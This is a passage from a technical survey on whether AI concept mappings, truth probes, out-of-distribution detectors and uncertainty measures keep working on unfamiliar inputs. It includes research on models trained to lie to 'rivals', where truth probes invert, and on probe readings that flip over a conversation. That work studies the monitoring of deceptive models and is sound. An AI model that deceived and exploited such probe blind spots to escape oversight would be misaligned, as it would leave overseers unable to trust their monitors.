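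Linear probes trained and tested on each dataset separately could still perform well. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain the information, but that their relation to correctness changes from one dataset to another. Haller and colleagues damaged the text instead of changing the task, so the two findings are compatible, and both kinds of failure probably occur.

The way a model encodes a concept can change with the type of task, the instructions in the prompt, and further training. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) found that the directions that mark correct answers are nearly perpendicular for different types of task, so probe weights that suit one type detect almost nothing in another. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that adding an instruction to the prompt shifts the truth direction, and shifts it further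 if the instruction asks the model to assess truth. In Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) found that extra training rotated the direction that separates reasoning tasks from factual recall, although a new probe could still tell them apart.

A probe can also give the opposite of the right reading. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained models to play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit (0 or 1). The model is rewarded for reporting the bit truthfully to allies and for reporting the opposite to rivals. With allies, the true bit and the rewarded answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be reading either one. With rivals, the two always differ, so a probe that reads the rewarded answer would give the opposite of the true bit.

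On Gemma 2 9B, a probe trained on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 when Jayabahu tested it on conversations with rivals, meaning it ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled ones with rivals, and it may have read a copy of the bit from the prompt. Even so, the activations clearly still contained the information.

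Testing on more conversations with allies would not have revealed the problem. In a related experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfectly accurate on new conversations with allies. On the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found inverted readings in Gemma 3 27B without training it to deceive. They first fitted a "factuality" direction to yes-or-no questions on topics such as basic science. The readings flipped when they told the model that it was opposite day and showed it some reversed answers. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data so that the probe would have to separate what is true from the answer the situation calls for, a remedy much like Jayabahu's.

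The new direction still inverted in longer conversations, including one about whether the model is conscious and a role play about the spiritual power of chakras. Readings flipped for questions on the conversation's topic but stayed roughly the same for general science questions. This happened even when a different model had written the conversation. A science-fiction story in the prompt had a much weaker effect when the prompt clearly framed it as a story.

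Inserting a few questions with known answers and confirming that the probe still reads them correctly might not reveal this failure. In these conversations, the probe would have read general science questions correctly while its readings on the topic under discussion were reversed. The inserted questions would have to be about that topic, and people may not know the answers.

What a detector could notice, and what an engineer should do next, depend on whether the information was lost or re-encoded. If the activations no longer distinguish true statements from false ones, no probe on them can help, and the system should abstain. The scores for true and false statements would also overlap, and someone who examined a large batch might see them bunch together. After an inversion, the scores can be as far apart as before, so the batch would look normal without labels. An AUROC of 0.006 reflects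 as clean a separation as one of 0.994, with the order reversed.

If the concept's direction has turned perpendicular to the probe's weights, the probe's scores for examples with and without the concept overlap, just as they would if the information were gone. To tell the two cases apart, engineers have to train a new probe on labelled examples from the new situation. If the new probe works, they have also repaired the mapping. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a measure of similarity between two truth directions predicts very accurately how well a probe will transfer between their domains. But engineers can't compute it without finding the direction in the new domain, which normally takes labelled examples from that domain.

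### Training that removes shortcuts

Some probes fail because they learned something other than the intended concept. For example, a model's correct answers to trivia questions may differ from its incorrect ones in length or phrasing, so a probe can score well by detecting those differences. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to detect whether the added word was right. They balanced the examples so that neither the answer nor the added word alone indicated whether that word was right.

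On Gemma 2 2B, this method performed about as well as an ordinary probe on questions from the training dataset, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.77. It did better on two unfamiliar datasets, scoring 0.74 compared with 0.65 on one and 0.65 compared with 0.54 on the other, which asks about obscure people and things. Across three small models, the new method did better in five of the six comparisons on these two datasets. Part of the gain could come from the fact that the two kinds of probe use activations from different tokens.

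The signal for obscure subjects was also easy to lose. When the researchers reduced Gemma's activations to the 16 directions that captured most of the training data, the probe kept about three quarters of its advantage over chance on the first two datasets but none on the third. Stacey and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared layers. Probes on the middle and last layers scored 0.58 and 0.52 on familiar data, but 0.27 and 0.06 on average on unfamiliar data, so a test on familiar examples gives little indication of which probe will work on unfamiliar ones.

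Bhandari and colleagues published their results in November 2026, but the three models they studied date from 2024. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 date from 2025. How far these findings apply to models released in 2026 is an open question.

The most encouraging result is for a narrower concept, which action word is paired with a given noun. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list of eight nouns, each paired with an action word, followed by 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. The pairs change every time, so the action word can't be inferred from the noun alone. When a model answered incorrectly, a probe picked the correct word 32% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight.

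The researchers then used disagreement between the probe and the model's answer to predict when the answer was wrong. On six small open models, they froze the probe and changed one thing at a time: the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of it. Under each change, disagreement still predicted errors better than the model's own confidence on all six models, by 0.100 AUROC on average. With two changes at once, it did so on five of the six.

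That shows that a frozen probe can remain useful on some unfamiliar inputs, but not that its readings were as accurate as before, because the model's confidence could have become less reliable too. The task was also artificial, with single-token answers, and the researchers chose the changes themselves.

All of these remedies remove a correlation in the training data between the concept and some other feature. An engineer can remove only the correlations they think of. Lampinen and colleagues had dealt with the one that opposite day revealed, but their probe still inverted in a conversation about chakras.

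### When neither label fits

A probe with two labels cannot indicate that neither applies. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) tested this on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Along with true and false statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, they wrote statements about things that don't exist, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate," so that a model could not have learned anything for or against them.

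Researchers used a statistical method called conformal prediction to let several existing true-or-false probes withhold a label. The probes still often confidently labelled the invented statements true or false. A linear probe measures position along only one direction, so it cannot detect how the activations for an invented statement differ from the others if the difference lies mainly in another direction, as when the example probe gave (1, 1) and (10, 19) the same score.

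Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore trained separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", using the activations at every token, and combined them. The combined probe was more accurate and transferred better between subjects. The directions for "true" and "false" were not simply opposites, which also suggests that a single scale from false to true is incomplete. Asking the models directly was not a good substitute, because they tended to overuse one of the three answers.

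The probe could have learned to assign the third label, "neither", by recognising strange words, because every "neither" statement in both training and testing contained invented names. The researchers found that their "true" direction influences what the models write, but they didn't test this for "neither".

A model lacking information about Staakess is a different problem from a concept having no settled application. With the two beams of nitrogen, the AI would have the velocity of every molecule, but "the gas is at 281 K" would still be neither true nor false in the ordinary sense, even though the statement contains no unfamiliar words. A probe with a third label can recognise such cases only if they resemble its training examples of "neither".

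Hate speech is closer to this kind of case, because people disagree about what counts. *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?* (Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee, 2026) compared activations in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B. For sentences about computer science and sentences from or about Shakespeare, the distance between the two groups was 1.41 times the distance within them. For tweets labelled as hate speech and other tweets about the same election, the ratio was 1.01, so the groups almost completely overlapped. But this measure combines all 2,880 activations and could miss a difference along a single direction, which the researchers did not train a probe to look for.

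In the same study, Ponde and colleagues tested two image classifiers, ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, which must choose from a fixed list of standard ImageNet categories. They showed the classifiers microscope images and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, neither of which is on the list. Images of cats produced similar patterns of activation. The patterns for rangoli varied much more, and the classifiers assigned the rangoli images to many unrelated categories.

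That scatter could warn engineers that a classifier has no suitable label. To see it, they need several images that someone has already recognised as showing the same thing, because the classifier simply returns a label for a single picture of a rangoli. Activations can also be unusual when a label still fits. Photographs of roads in Turkey departed from the pattern that Ponde and colleagues had built from roads in India, though "road" describes both equally well.

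## Does an unfamiliar input mean that the mapping has failed?

Engineers usually have no labels for the cases where they most need to check a reading. They can still measure how closely an input resembles the examples they used to fit the mapping. An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector does this and raises an alarm when the resemblance is too weak. The photographs of Turkish roads might well set off such a detector, even though "road" is the correct label for them. The alarm's usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar inputs and failed mappings occur together.

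### Four measures of familiarity

Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for each of its K labels, and the softmax formula turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the *maximum softmax probability*, the largest p_k, is low. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used it to look for both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs, but warned that the probability on its own is a misleading guide to confidence.

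One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of (10, 4) and (2, −4) both give a top probability of 99.75%, though the second pair shows much weaker evidence for either label. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed keeping the overall size of the logits by using the *energy score*:

E = −log(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

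The energy is about −10 for the first pair and −2 for the second, and an input with a higher energy counts as less familiar. The paper gives a real example from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network's top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. On six sets of foreign images, with the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the energy score wrongly accepted an average of 33% of the foreign ones, compared with 51% for the softmax probability. The energy score's average AUROC was only about 0.01 higher, and its AUROC was lower on two of the six sets.

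A third measure uses the network's *features*, the activations in the layer just before the logits. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the features of the training examples with each label c to get a centre μ_c. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around their centres. The squared *Mahalanobis distance* of a new input with features z is

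d² = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest centre. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ has the effect of measuring each direction in units of its usual spread. Suppose that there are two uncorrelated features with variances of 1 and 0.01, centred on (0, 0). Then

d² = x²/1 + y²/0.01

so the point (3, 0) lies at a distance of √9 = 3, and the point (0, 1) lies at √(1/0.01) = 10. An ordinary ruler would put them at 3 and 1. The second point is the more unusual because it is ten standard deviations out along a feature that hardly ever varies. A distance like this can also notice changes that leave a probe's reading the same, such as the move from activations of (1, 1) to (10, 19), because it counts directions that the probe's weights ignore.

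The fourth approach is to train a *generative model*, which learns to produce images like the training examples, and use it to estimate p(x), the probability density of the input x. An input with a low density counts as unfamiliar.

### Changes in appearance and changes in kind

Tamang and colleagues define the two main kinds of shift using P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y|X), the distribution of correct labels for a given input. In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays the same, as with the dog in a raincoat. In a *semantic shift*, P(Y|X) changes, as when a fox appears.

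They add that P(Y|X) can change even when P(X) doesn't. Suppose that a social network broadens its definition of hate speech. New posts may look just like the old ones, but the correct label for some of them has changed. A detector that examines only the posts will miss this change, however well it measures familiarity.

With covariate shifts, false alarms are the more common problem. When Guérin and colleagues brightened their test images, the classifier still got 80.4% right at the second of four settings. Rejecting all the images at that setting would discard about four right answers for each wrong one. Guérin and colleagues point out that no particular brightness level marks where the images become OOD, so whoever builds the test has to choose one.

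Their simulated perfect detector missed a larger share of errors on familiar images that had been brightened, blurred or pixelated than on images of new kinds of object. It also rejected many correct answers.

One of their remedies brings a detector slightly closer to measuring validity. Engineers normally fit a detector to all the training images, including those that the network misclassifies (127 out of 50,000 in one case), so the detector treats similar images as safe. Leaving out the misclassified images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of alarms were correct either way.

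### Features the network never learned

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li et al.) argues that better formulas will not solve the problem of detecting unfamiliar inputs, because a network trained only on familiar classes may not have learned anything that distinguishes them.

The network that detected dogs at an AUROC of only 0.537 was 95% accurate on the airplanes, cats and trucks it had trained on. Something like fur, which dogs also have, may be enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck. In a similar test, a small network was trained on cars and trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as real trucks.

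To find out how much error comes from missing features, the researchers built an "oracle", a linear classifier trained on labelled features from both familiar and foreign images. Ordinary detectors don't have those labels. The researchers tested the oracle on four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using three sets of foreign images: objects outside those categories, textures, and wild species.

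Even the oracle couldn't fully separate the hardest set, the objects outside the 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues call its shortfall from a perfect AUROC irreducible, which is a little too strong because the oracle was limited to a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. The shortfall shrinks slowly as networks get larger. On this set, it was still over 5% for the largest network they tried, which was trained on images from across the internet.

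Another part of the error comes from learned features that don't help tell familiar images from foreign ones. The Mahalanobis distance adds up departures in every direction, including many in which both kinds of image vary equally. The researchers found the directions in which the combined set of familiar and foreign images varied most, kept the best-performing number of them, from 32 to 256, and computed the distance from those alone. AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. In the two vision transformers, a more recent design, this closed nearly all of the gap between the ordinary distance and the oracle.

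That choice required having the foreign images in advance, and it didn't transfer to other kinds of images. In one transformer, the 32 directions that helped detect objects outside the 1,000 categories made textures and wild species considerably harder to detect.

The gas shows why this can happen. An engineer who knows about the two opposed beams could build a detector that compares the temperatures along the three axes, since these agree in still nitrogen but not in the beams. Now suppose a tank holds six beams, one pair along each axis, with a sixth of the molecules in each beam and every molecule moving at 500 metres per second. The temperature along each axis is 281 K, so the detector accepts the tank. But the gas is still out of equilibrium, and if its molecules start without rotation, it will settle at about 168 K, as the two beams would. The engineer could catch this case by checking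 whether the molecules' speeds vary as they would at equilibrium, but would have to think of that check first.

Training on examples of "other" things has the same limit. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines and to label anything else "other", using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network labelled bottles and cans correctly but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

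A related method trains a network to be unsure about a large set of images from outside its usual training data. This improved detection in most tests involving new kinds of object, but it also made the mapping less accurate for familiar objects whose appearance had changed, with a drop of more than 10%.

### Unsure about familiar images, sure about foreign ones

Detectors based on logits can also fail because a network can be unsure which label to choose for reasons unrelated to novelty. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues tested how well detectors distinguished such photographs from foreign images, the AUROC was only about 0.6. On pictures of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet category, the networks were as confident as on familiar photographs, and the detectors did no better than chance. Across 14 networks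 and three foreign sets, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones.

Some of these misses may not matter to someone who wants to know whether a mapping holds. The researchers also tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was 96.3% accurate on familiar kinds of text. At the same kind of threshold, every detector accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs drawn from image captions. The researchers count each accepted pair as an error, but the same three labels apply to these pairs, so accepting one is the right decision whenever BART labels it correctly.

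### Likely images that the model has never seen

Generative models estimate how probable an input is instead of how to label it, which seems a more direct way to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they can rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension and house numbers averaged 2.39, where a lower figure means the model rates the image as more likely.

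Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the difference in log-likelihood adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. This means the model gave a typical house number roughly 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. The researchers found the same reversal with handwritten digits shown to a model trained on pictures of clothing, and in two other types of generative model. But a model trained on house numbers gave CIFAR-10 images a lower likelihood than house numbers.

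When there are many dimensions, a point can easily have high density without being typical of the distribution. In a bell-shaped distribution over 3,072 independent numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, nearly every sample lies about √3,072 ≈ 55 from the centre. Yet the density is highest at the centre, where samples practically never fall. A model can therefore assign a very high density to an image with unusually little variation, even if it resembles nothing in the training set. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the reversal by the means and variances of the two sets of images and the curvature of the model.

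*Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) disputes how general the problem is. It attributes the reversal to particular designs, including Glow, and finds it less severe, though still present, in more flexible models. A simple bell-shaped distribution fitted to the data was also highly competitive. The paper concludes that if a model is flexible enough, the problem comes mainly from how well training fits it.

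A better fit would not answer the objection that Li and colleagues raise, which applies even to a perfect density model. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign increases with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x)

and a generative model trained on familiar data supplies only the denominator.

They illustrate this with familiar numbers drawn from a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign numbers from one centred on 2, both with a variance of 1. The true density of the familiar numbers is highest at 0, so a detector that uses it flags numbers far from 0 on either side. Its AUROC is 0.855. A detector that treats larger numbers as more suspicious reaches 0.921, and a density model wrongly centred far to the left would rank the numbers the same way. If the foreign numbers were centred on −2 instead, the second detector would score 0.079. The best detector therefore depends on what the foreign inputs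 are like, which is usually unknown.

They also tested a diffusion model, the kind used in many modern image generators, trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well at detecting wild species but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to the textures, the model could often reconstruct them accurately despite never having trained on them.

### Where detection works

A feature-based detector does very well on the same pair of image sets that Glow failed on. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested whether it could detect images of house numbers. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.899, and the Mahalanobis distance on the final features reached 0.939. Combining distances from several layers and slightly adjusting each input raised this to 0.991. In this case, the classifier had learned features that separate the two sets.

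Detection can also work on inputs closer to the training data. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) removed one type of document at a time from a classifier's training data, retrained the classifier and tested whether detectors would flag the missing type. For memos, résumés, forms and scientific papers, three detectors had AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.94.

An earlier test with memos gave 0.326, far below chance, because the benchmark mislabeled memos as OOD. Both the classifier and the detector had been trained on memos, so the detector was correct to treat them as familiar.

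Balachandran also found a harder case, in which the missing category was newsgroup posts about Macintosh hardware. Every detector scored between 0.51 and 0.60, while a linear classifier trained with labels reached 0.88. Across 19 settings, classifiers trained with labels scored between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector that worked without labels matched them. This supports Li and colleagues' claim that networks often contain the relevant information in directions that a detector cannot pick out.

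An engineer must also choose among these methods. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores across several networks, three training methods and four image collections, and found that no score was best everywhere. On convolutional networks (an older design), the energy score and the largest logit did best when foreign images were close to the familiar ones, while scores based on the geometry of the features did best when the images were more distant. On vision transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an image's features lay outside the directions in which familiar features vary.

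Scores based on softmax probabilities were the best at finding ordinary mistakes on familiar images in both designs. A detector chosen for its record on unfamiliar images may therefore be poor at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion after comparing six detectors.

The best choice of score is partly predictable. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier measured how tightly a network's features cluster by class and used this to recommend a shortlist of scores, without running foreign images through the new network. When they moved from one convolutional network to another, the best score on the shortlist had a shortfall from the ideal choice 55% to 80% smaller than that of the strongest single score. For networks trained on ImageNet and for vision transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well.

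### Checking which features stop matching

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) use a *sparse autoencoder* to show what is strange about an input, which a distance doesn't reveal. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents activations as a combination of a limited number of features from a long list, then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Because only some features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a spider on its web.

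For each class, the researchers average these features over the training images to get a typical pattern μ. When a new image with features z arrives, they take the class that the classifier predicts and compute

s = z·μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

which is 1 when the two patterns have the same proportions and 0 when they have no active features in common. They average this over several layers, and a low result raises an alarm.

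With a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, the method had an AUROC of 0.986 on handwritten digits and 0.964 on wild species, but only 0.726 on SSB-Hard, whose categories closely resemble ImageNet's. It averaged 0.924 over eight sets of unfamiliar images, compared with 0.894 for the best alternative. With an older convolutional network, the averages were much closer, at 0.896 and 0.893, and the method scored 0.643 on SSB-Hard, well below the 0.725 from simply using the largest logit.

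The researchers then had GPT-5.5, a commercial model from OpenAI, look at the 25 training images that activated each feature most strongly and describe what they had in common. GPT-5.5 also judged whether the descriptions of an image's most active features fit that image. It judged that they fit more often for 200 familiar images than for 200 images of new things or 200 images whose appearance had changed. The difference was larger in the later layers.

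This method comes closer to testing a concept mapping than any familiarity score does. The description names a human concept, the feature's activation indicates whether that concept is present, and GPT-5.5 checks this against the image. However, the same model wrote and graded the descriptions, and it was told to reject only clear mismatches. Agreement also fell for images that still belonged to their original class, so a mismatched feature doesn't prove that the final label is wrong. The method also requires a judge who can look at the input and already understands the concept, and there may be no such judge for an AI that represents the world in ways people don't understand.

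### A hot tank and a cool reading

Suppose that engineers fit a Mahalanobis detector to the density and mean energy of their trusted nitrogen tanks, whose temperatures are spread evenly between 260 and 320 K. The average temperature is then 290 K and the standard deviation is about 17 K. A tank of still nitrogen at 900 K and the usual density is 35 standard deviations from the average, so the detector flags it, although the temperature formula works for it. The two opposed beams, with their reading of 281 K, are only about half a standard deviation from the average, so the detector accepts them.

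Giving the detector every molecule's velocity would let it catch the beams, but it would still flag the hot tank, which is new. An alarm therefore means the engineers have no record of the mapping working on inputs like this one. The sensible response is to test the mapping by putting a thermometer in the tank, and to add hot tanks to the trusted set if the mapping's temperature matches the thermometer's.

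When the detector raises no alarm, the features it measures resemble those of cases where the mapping worked. If those features leave out what the concept depends on, as density and mean energy do here, the detector passes the beams and nobody has a reason to check them with the thermometer.

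## Does the AI's own uncertainty reveal that a concept no longer applies?

An AI's low confidence in its own reading is another possible warning sign, and checking it requires no record of familiar inputs. But an AI can be unsure for several reasons. Suppose a classifier sorts tanks of nitrogen into "cool", meaning below 290 K, and "warm". The classifier may be unsure because the tank is very close to 290 K and the sensors are noisy. It may have trained on too few tanks to place the boundary accurately. Or the tank may hold the two opposed beams, which are neither cool nor warm.

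Uncertainty from noisy sensors is *aleatoric*, meaning that more training examples of the same kind would not remove it. Uncertainty from having too few examples is *epistemic*, and more examples could remove it. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) stress in their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* that this division is a modelling convention, because the same variation can count as either kind depending on the model and its inputs. Neither kind covers uncertainty about whether the beams are "cool" or "warm", because those words have no settled meaning for such a gas.

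### Probabilities that sum to one

The classifier's two probabilities always sum to one, so any doubt about "cool" becomes belief in "warm". Let A be the statement that the concept applies to this tank. A person would want three probabilities:

P(cool) + P(warm) + P(not A) = 1

The classifier in effect returns P(cool | A) and P(warm | A), where A means that one of its labels fits. Suppose P(cool | A) is 0.99 but P(A), the chance that the concept applies, is only 0.01. Then P(cool) is 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.01, but the classifier returns 0.99, as it would if the concept certainly applied.

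An even split between the labels also fails to show that neither applies, because 50% each is the right output for an ordinary tank at 290 K. Engineers can add a "neither" label, as Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad did for truth, or give each label its own yes-or-no probability so that both can be low. Either change lets the classifier reject both labels, but it still has to learn when to do so, and a training set of still nitrogen contains no examples.

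### Networks that disagree

The standard way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is a *deep ensemble*. Engineers train several networks on the same examples from different random starting points and average their probabilities. The networks should agree on inputs where the training examples determine the answer and may disagree on others.

Engineers measure the uncertainty in a set of probabilities by their *entropy*:

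H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_K log₂ p_K)

For two labels, this is 0 bits when one label is certain and 1 bit when the two are equally likely. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged probabilities splits into two parts:

total entropy = average entropy of the networks + disagreement

The average entropy serves as the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty and the disagreement as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Here are four cases with two networks, in bits:

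| Probability of "cool" from each network | Total entropy | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 50% and 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% and 40% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Total entropy is the same in the top three rows, although only the networks in the top row strongly contradict each other. The 60–40 row shows a known weakness of the disagreement term, which stays low even though the networks favour different labels, because neither network is confident. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites evidence that existing estimators perform near chance when the inputs are ambiguous. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) uses the disagreement term because it has worked well in practice, but accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't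 be cleanly separated.

Gillis and Trappenberg describe alternative measures that compare the networks in pairs. Some respond more strongly to disagreement, but all return zero in the bottom row, where the networks share the same confidence, so no measure of disagreement can reveal when that confidence is wrong.

The beams produce this bottom row if the networks receive only density and mean energy, which are the same as for still nitrogen at 281 K. Adding more networks would not help.

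If the networks are given every molecule's velocity, whether they disagree depends on the rule each has learned. One might average over all three axes, another might use only the axis along the beams, and a third might use an axis across them. These rules agree on still nitrogen but give 281, 842 and 0 K for the beams, and that disagreement would be a useful warning. But different random starting points don't guarantee different rules, so some researchers train classifiers to differ on purpose.

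More data can even make the ensemble more confident about the beams. Suppose engineers assume that T = c·m⟨|v|²⟩/k, where only the constant c is unknown. Each new tank of still nitrogen narrows the plausible values of c around 1/3, so the plausible readings for the beams narrow around 281 K. Epistemic uncertainty correctly shrinks because the engineers have learned the constant, but their calculation never included doubt about whether the formula applies to the beams.

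### Ranges with a guaranteed error rate

*Conformal prediction* turns a model's single answers into ranges that contain the truth at a chosen rate. Suppose engineers compare the mapping's reading with a thermometer in each of 99 tanks they didn't use to fit the mapping. They sort the 99 errors by size and find that the 90th smallest is 0.8 K. For the next tank, they report the reading plus or minus 0.8 K. This range has at least a 90% chance of containing the true temperature.

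The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that the 100 tanks were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new tank's error is then equally likely to hold any place in the ranking of all 100, and at least 90 of those places are within the limit. In general, with n set-aside cases and an allowed miss rate of α, engineers use the error whose rank is

(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

They need no assumptions about how the model works or how its errors are distributed. A poor model simply gets wide ranges.

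Gillis and Trappenberg list two limitations, one of which is that a distribution shift breaks exchangeability. For the bottle on the aircraft, the engineers would report a range from 350.2 to 351.8 K, although the nitrogen is at 281 K. The range is no wider than for any other tank, so its width does not reveal the error. For the beams, the engineers would report 280.2 to 281.8 K, although the beams have no true temperature.

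The other limitation is that the guarantee is an average over all cases. If one kind of tank makes up 10% of the total, the mapping can fail on every tank of that kind and still meet the 90% guarantee, as long as its ranges cover the truth on all the rest.

For a classifier, conformal prediction returns a set of labels, which can be empty. An empty set doesn't reliably show that no label applies. Suppose the method keeps every label with a probability of at least 80%. A tank at 290 K with probabilities of 50% for each label gets an empty set, while the beams get only the label "cool" if the classifier gives it a 99% probability.

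### Confidence and irrelevant details

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so engineers can calculate the probability it assigned to its own answer. *Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) tests whether this measure of confidence depends on relevant information. In one of its physics problems, an object with a mass of 2 kilograms moves at 6 metres per second in a laboratory with a floor area of 10 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, correctly gives the kinetic energy as 36 joules. It gives the same answer when the floor area is 80 square metres, but its probability for that answer is lower by a factor of 2.8.

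The researchers wrote 155 problems in four versions each and used algebra software to prove that the changed detail could not affect the answer. They called a problem sensitive if the probability of the correct answer fell by a factor of about 1.65 or more. Of the 140 problems in the main test, half were sensitive for Qwen and 23% for Llama 3.1 8B. The largest drops came when an irrelevant number nearly matched the answer. For example, one problem with an answer of 6.928 newton-metres also mentioned a separate torque of 6.9.

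Before Qwen answered, they tried to predict which problems were sensitive. A linear probe on its activations had an AUROC of 0.760, and the entropy of its next-token probabilities, fitted to the same labels, had an AUROC of 0.727. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141, so the experiment doesn't show that either is better. With false alarms limited to 10% of stable problems, entropy identified 36% of the sensitive ones and the probe 29%. A probe on activations therefore doesn't necessarily add much to a simpler measure of output uncertainty.

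Kinetic energy applies equally well in all four versions of the moving-object problem. The experiment tests whether irrelevant details change the AI's confidence, and it shows that confidence can fall even when the concept still applies and the answer is correct.

### Sampling several answers

Token probabilities also mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the wording. A model may be certain that the capital of France is Paris but divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) removes doubt about the wording by sampling ten answers to the same question. A program puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, then computes the entropy over the groups, called the *semantic entropy*. Ten versions of "Paris" have a semantic entropy of 0 bits. If five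 answers named one protein as a drug's target and five named another, it would be 1 bit.

Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for the entropy of the exact wording. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples. A classifier trained on the models' activations scored 0.687, and did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset.

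The method is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. They point out that it does not help when a model is systematically wrong. A model that applies the kinetic formula to the beams would answer "281 K" every time, giving a semantic entropy of zero. If it gave ten different temperatures, the high entropy would not show whether the question has no answer or the model is bad at arithmetic.

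Grouping answers by meaning also takes judgement about which differences matter. The researchers asked when a television service was launched, and some answers gave the full date while others gave only the year. The program treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer.

### Wrong answers and unanswerable questions

In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested whether the signs of a wrong answer are also signs of a question that has no answer. The experiments used five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters and SelfAware, a benchmark of answerable and unanswerable questions. Wagner trained classifiers on the model's confidence in its answer and its activations at the end of the question.

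The models' confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.64 and 0.84. It separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67, and larger models did no better. The models' activations separated the same two kinds of question with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99.

The activation result is weaker than it looks, because a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.87. It could do so because SelfAware's unanswerable questions come from different sources than the answerable ones and cover different subjects, including philosophy. Wagner therefore turned to CREPE, a set of questions that people asked on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. About a quarter of them rest on a false assumption. On CREPE, word counts scored 0.59, confidence 0.50 to 0.58, and linear probes on the activations 0.69 to 0.73. The models were about as confident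 when answering questions with false assumptions as when answering sound ones, although their activations differed somewhat.

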